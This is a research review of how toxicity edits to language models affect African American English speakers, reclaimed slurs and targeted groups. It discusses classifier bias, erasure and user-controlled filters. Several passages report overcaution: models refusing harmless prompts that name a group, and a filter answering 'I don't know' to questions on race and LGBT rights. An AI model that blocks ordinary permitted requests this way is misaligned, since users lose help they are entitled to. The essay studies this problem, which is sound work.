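Larger corpora of reclaimed slurs are feasible, since Chance and colleagues collected about 12,000 posts containing slurs before choosing their 300. Finding annotators was harder than finding text. Their first survey drew 54 responses, but only 21 people finished the task, which paid them $45 each.

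### Groups that nobody listed

A list of groups will never be complete. Borkan and colleagues acknowledge this about their own list, which covers gender, sexual orientation, religion, race and disability but not dialect.

Researchers can partly make up for this by searching for groups they didn't think of. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) compared predefined and discovered groups with everyone else, and required stronger evidence because it made many comparisons. For a toxicity edit, researchers could collect the harmless texts whose perplexity rose most, look for a shared pattern, and then test it on new texts.

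This takes more data. With 20 groups, the same kind of correction would raise the number of prompts in the refusal example from 434 to about 830. The search also can't find groups whose writing isn't in the collection. Welbl and colleagues cite an estimate that 0.07% of the web documents in C4 are in AAE, so a random sample of 10,000 documents would contain about seven.

### When "unchanged" may be the wrong target

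In-group annotators often disagree about reclaimed slurs, so it isn't obvious that an edit should leave the model's treatment of these words unchanged. This objection is strongest for text the model writes. Readers who disagree about a post may still want the model to understand it, so it is still reasonable to require, at a minimum, that an edit leave the model's comprehension unchanged.

For generated text, researchers can break down results by how annotators voted instead of using a single majority label. They would count a new refusal to help with a post as damage if nearly all annotators accepted the post. If annotators were divided, researchers would report the change without calling it good or bad. The corpus that Chance and Chang reused also labels the context of each slur, such as a quotation, sarcasm or a discussion of the word itself, so researchers could check whether an edit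 affects some uses more than others. But with 100 posts per slur, many of these categories would have too few posts to measure the effect.

Leaving the model's behavior unchanged can also be too low a standard. If the original model already misinterprets AAE, an edit that preserves the problem passes the locality test, even though the model still works less well for AAE speakers than for others.

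### Judging with a biased classifier

Using the same classifier to guide an edit and to score the result hides the classifier's mistakes. If an edit made a model write "I saw him yesterday" instead of "I saw his ass yesterday", the Perspective score would fall sharply even though the original insulted nobody.

A different classifier helps only if it makes different mistakes. Welbl and colleagues used one classifier to filter their model's output and Perspective to score it, but both were trained on ratings of online comments. Ong and colleagues used a separate language model as a judge so that models wouldn't rate themselves, but a separate judge can still share a bias against AAE with those models.

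Kaplan argues that a judge's biases mostly cancel out when the same judge rates a model before and after a change. This doesn't hold when the change falls within the judge's blind spots. For example, if the judge rates AAE as toxic, that bias wouldn't cancel out when the change is to replace AAE with standard English.

People, including some AAE speakers, therefore need to check the toxicity scores. Rating every text would be expensive, so Welbl and colleagues rated a sample that included more of the texts with high classifier scores, then weighted the ratings to correct for the imbalance. They used 300 texts per setting, with at least three ratings each. They note that their instructions didn't mention dialect or race, so some raters may not have known that Black speakers reclaim offensive words. A new study could tell raters the dialect of each text, as Sap and colleagues did.

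## Who bears the cost, who gains and who decides

A locality test can show how much an edit damages a model's handling of each kind of text. To decide whether the edit is worth making, a developer also has to know who writes or needs that text and what they lose.

### Four kinds of cost

The most direct harm is worse service for people who write in African American English (AAE) or greet a friend with a reclaimed slur. They get confused answers to messages that the unedited model would have handled well.

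People can often avoid this by changing how they write, but that takes effort too. Cunningham, Blodgett and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impacts of Language Technologies’ Performance Disparities*, interviewed 19 African American speakers of AAE in 2021, mostly about voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. One said "you have to alter your voice to make it more white sounding". Another let a daughter use the smart speaker instead because it never understood the participant's speech. These systems had no toxicity edits, so the interviews show how people cope with poor service in general. They also suggest that usage data could hide the damage from an edit, because few failures would be recorded for speakers who switch to standard English before they type. Cunningham and colleagues propose counting how often people switch dialect or correct the output.

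The third harm is that topics disappear from what a model writes. This affects people who want to discuss their own identity and readers who never learn what the model left out. Some people stop asking about these topics. In *Should AI Mimic People?*, Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) interviewed 13 Black American users of AI writing tools. One avoided using AI for anything explicitly about race, expecting it to overlook Black history, as schoolbooks often do.

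Missing safety information mainly affects people who use drugs and those around them. The evidence comes from unedited chatbots, but the possible harm is the most serious of the four. Rewording is also less likely to help, because although an AAE speaker can switch to standard English, it is hard to ask about the signs of a heroin overdose without mentioning heroin.

### When a missing topic counts as erasure

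Critics often call the disappearance of a topic or dialect "erasure". Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), a different team from that of *Beyond Local Edits*, try to define the word precisely in *On Defining Erasure Harms for NLP*. In their definition, a text erases something if it plays that thing down compared with an alternative text that does less to repeat an undesirable social or historical pattern.

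Their main example is an automatic news summary in which a man "died in an officer-involved shooting". A better summary would be "police officers shot and killed him", because critics have documented how news reports obscure the role of the police in such deaths.

EigenShift, which edits a model's output layer, led to a similar sentence in a news-style continuation. It changed the alleged rape of a girl to an "assault" in which men were "allegedly involved". The table applies the six parts of the definition to this case.

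| What a critic has to specify | The EigenShift sentence |
|---|---|
| Target: who or what the text erases | The rape of a girl |
| Object of analysis: where to look | The edited model's continuation |
| Background conditions: the pattern to avoid repeating | Accounts that play down sexual violence |
| Base knowledge: what the text ought to reflect | Unclear, because the model made up the continuation |
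| Alternative: a better text | The unedited wording |
| De-emphasis: how the text plays down the target | It names a vaguer crime, in which the men are only "involved" |

The weakness in the charge of erasure is that the model was inventing a story, so there was no known event for it to conceal. The charge would be much stronger if the edited model used the same wording to summarize an article about a real rape, because the summary could be compared with the article.

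The definition can't settle disagreements about values, but it does make clear what is in dispute. If a developer prefers "assault" because it is less distressing to read, a critic would have to argue that playing down sexual violence is worse than distressing the reader.

For dialect, Liu and colleagues distinguish erasure from "quality-of-service" harm, where a system works better for some groups than for others. The two often occur together, since a system that fails AAE speakers also treats their dialect as illegitimate. But an edit could cause erasure without the other harm. A model that understood every AAE message but could reply only in standard English might serve AAE speakers well while erasing their dialect from its own writing.

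### A loss that was already there

Models serve AAE speakers worse even before anyone edits them. In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) looked for this gap at several stages of building and running a model, using pairs of texts with the same meaning in AAE and standard English. One stage involves reward models, which score answers during preference training.

| Stage | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
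| Splitting text into tokens | Tokens per word | 0.07 more for AAE |
| Pretraining | Average loss per token in nine models | About 0.56 higher for AAE |
| Preference training | Ten reward models' scores for the same answer to a problem in each dialect | Higher for standard English on algorithm problems, higher for AAE on logic and planning |
| Use | GPT-5.5's accuracy on reasoning problems | 88.0% for AAE, 91.1% for standard English |

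A loss difference of 0.56 means perplexity is about 1.75 times as high on AAE. GPT-5.5 made about a third more errors on the AAE problems, and the other seven models also did worse on them. How models split words into tokens doesn't fully explain the accuracy gap. When Elle made nine models read the problems one character at a time, the gap widened in five and narrowed in four.

Elle also compared gradients, which show how training on a text would change a model's weights. The gradients for the AAE and standard versions of a problem were less similar (average cosine 0.35) than those for two unrelated standard English texts (0.57). Deleting 15% of a text's characters had about the same effect as changing its dialect. Elle concludes that models find AAE harder to learn from. The higher loss fits that conclusion, but the gradients alone don't establish it, because a text in another dialect should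 teach a model different words and grammar.

Elle trained no models, so the study can't show whether a toxicity edit would make the gap larger. The arithmetic is simple, though. If the gap in loss is $G$ before an edit, and the edit does extra damage $D_{\text{AAE}}$ to AAE compared with matched standard English, the gap afterwards is

$$G+D_{\text{AAE}}.$$

With $G=0.56$ and an illustrative $D_{\text{AAE}}$ of 0.2, perplexity on AAE would rise from 1.75 to 2.14 times that on standard English. Detoxification widened the gap in GPT-2, but nobody has measured $D_{\text{AAE}}$ for a toxicity edit on a current model.

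Even an edit with a $D_{\text{AAE}}$ of zero could widen the gap in accuracy. If a model is less confident in its correct answers to AAE questions, an equal disturbance will make more of them wrong.

The reward models' preferences were small and changed direction with the task, so they wouldn't push a model consistently towards or away from AAE. But the tasks were reasoning problems, and a reward model might score casual AAE differently when rating toxicity.

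### The same groups also gain

Many of the people whose harmless text an edit may suppress are also frequent targets of toxic text. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (2025), a study of languages used in Singapore, had models fill in the blanks in hateful statements. It reports that Mistral's answers in Singlish, a local variety of English, often named gay people and women, and that most models showed bias against people with disabilities or mental health problems. *Navigating the Rabbit Hole* (2025) found that people with mental illnesses appeared disproportionately often in Mistral's toxic stories, even when the first prompt hadn't mentioned them.

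Safeguards already protect some groups more than others. In *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) adapted 800 requests for harmful text from the WildGuardMix dataset to target each of 41 groups. They sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. The models generally refused most often when the targets were transgender people, Jews, Muslims or Mexicans, and least often when they were men, Americans or heterosexual people. For GPT-4o, the differences by gender weren't statistically significant.

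This protection may come from the same sensitivity to group names that causes over-refusal. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that a group's name alone can make a model refuse a harmless prompt. It also finds that models blocked attacks on disabled people less reliably than attacks on prominent racial and religious groups. Disabled people may therefore have more to gain from a further reduction in toxicity than groups that existing safeguards already protect well.

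The harms also differ between groups. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) tested commercial moderation services and found the strongest bias against LGBTQIA+ terms. Terms for Latinx people mostly received lower toxicity scores than the matching terms for white people.

Two members of the same group can also fare differently. Suppose, for illustration, that an edit spares each of two Black users eight insulting outputs a year. One writes only in standard English and loses nothing. The other sends 500 messages a year in AAE, and the edit spoils 5% of the answers, or 25. The second user benefits overall only if an insult is more than about three times as bad as a spoiled answer. This example leaves out people who never use the model but might receive abuse written with it. They gain from the edit without getting worse answers.

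People also disagree about what counts as a loss. In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) asked 104 Black Americans when a model should use African American English (AAE). Respondents tended to prefer standard English in formal settings, were more open to AAE in casual ones, and valued being able to choose. Another 228 Black Americans rated AAE written by three models and on average found it about as authentic as real speech, but they thought Llama 3's continuations of tweets sounded slightly mocking.

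Basoah and colleagues had participants write gossip as if texting a best friend, then asked ChatGPT to continue in the same style. One participant gave it an "A for effort", while another called it "almost disrespectful". An edit that stopped a model from writing AAE might suit the second participant and disappoint the first. But the second still wanted AI to understand AAE, so a loss of understanding would hurt both.

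### Who can undo the damage

An operator can switch an output filter off for one user and leave it on for everyone else. Gemini's safety filters, for example, have several settings, and Khorramrouz and Levy tested the model with the filters on and off. An operator can also turn activation steering up or down for each conversation.

An edit to a model's weights affects everyone who uses a product built on that model, including people who don't know about the edit. A company that finds a problem with it has to restore the original weights or retrain the model, and ordinary users can do neither. One benefit is that someone who wants to write abuse can't simply switch the edit off.

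In *Recourse for Reclamation*, Chien, McKee and colleagues (2024) tested a filter that gives users some control. It used Perspective to score every two- and three-word phrase in a chatbot's reply for toxicity. If the worst phrase scored below 0.35, the user saw the reply. If it scored 0.7 or more, the user saw a stock message ending in "I don't know". Between those limits, the system listed the worst phrases and asked whether the user wanted to see the reply anyway. If so, it asked how to treat similar replies in future. The platform sets the upper limit, for example to avoid legal trouble.

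Chien and colleagues recruited 30 volunteers at Google DeepMind and analyzed the results for 27. Each had two conversations about identity, of up to ten minutes each, with Chinchilla, an older Google DeepMind model. One conversation used this system and the other used an ordinary fixed filter, in random order.

The new system scored 66.8 out of 100 for usability, compared with 58.9 for the fixed filter (a difference of 7.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.6 to 13.8). Users also saw 2.4 stock messages per conversation instead of 4.8. Some of that drop follows from the design, since the system let users choose whether to see replies that the fixed filter would have blocked, and they always chose to see them.

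In 68.3% of cases, users then answered "yes" when asked "should we filter responses like this in the future?" Chien and colleagues interpret this as a wish for more control, but some users may have been asking for more filtering.

Users also felt less able to change the chatbot's responses than with the fixed filter, by 0.81 points on a five-point scale. Chien and colleagues suggest that the choices may have raised expectations that the system didn't meet.

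The filter also changed what people talked about. One participant mostly discussed class because questions about race and LGBT rights kept producing "I don't know". The replies that Perspective flagged included a list of feminist books.

There are several objections to leaving such choices to users:

- Correcting a filter takes effort, and most of the work falls on people whose language the classifier misjudges. Chien and colleagues acknowledge the psychological burden.
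- A harasser can approve a slur as easily as someone who reclaims it. The upper limit restricts this, but it relies on the same classifier, so a friendly message that Perspective badly misjudges stays blocked.
- Users don't have to state their race or sexuality, but a saved list of the slurs they allow could reveal it.

The pilot can't show how much these problems matter in practice. The volunteers came from groups interested in responsible AI, and Chien and colleagues collected no demographic information, so nobody knows how many of them use reclaimed slurs.

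### Who should set the boundary

Developers have a strong claim to decide what a model suppresses when its output could hurt someone other than the user. They can set a limit that a harasser can't lower, and they may be legally responsible for the result. But they may not know the language they are restricting. Several people in Cunningham and colleagues' interviews blamed the failures of language technology on a lack of Black speakers involved in designing it. One added that hiring them isn't enough if they don't feel comfortable raising problems.

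Affected communities know the language best, and Cunningham et al. and Chien et al. both want them involved in design. But members disagree, especially about reclaimed slurs. A panel that set one rule for everyone would overrule part of the community it represents, and someone would first have to choose its members.

Leaving the choice to individual users avoids that problem, and it fits what Sandoval and colleagues' participants wanted. It works best when only the user is affected, because a user's settings can't protect the target of an insult that the user asks the model to write.

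It therefore seems reasonable to divide the decision by who is affected. Users could choose which dialect and reclaimed words appear in text written for them, while developers set firm limits on threats and harassment. Communities could write and check tests of whether those limits also suppress harmless text.

This division works only if developers leave users some choices. A permanent edit is easier to defend when it targets text such as threats against real people than when it targets words whose meaning depends on the speaker. Understanding African American English shouldn't be optional, because nobody gains when a model misreads a friendly message.
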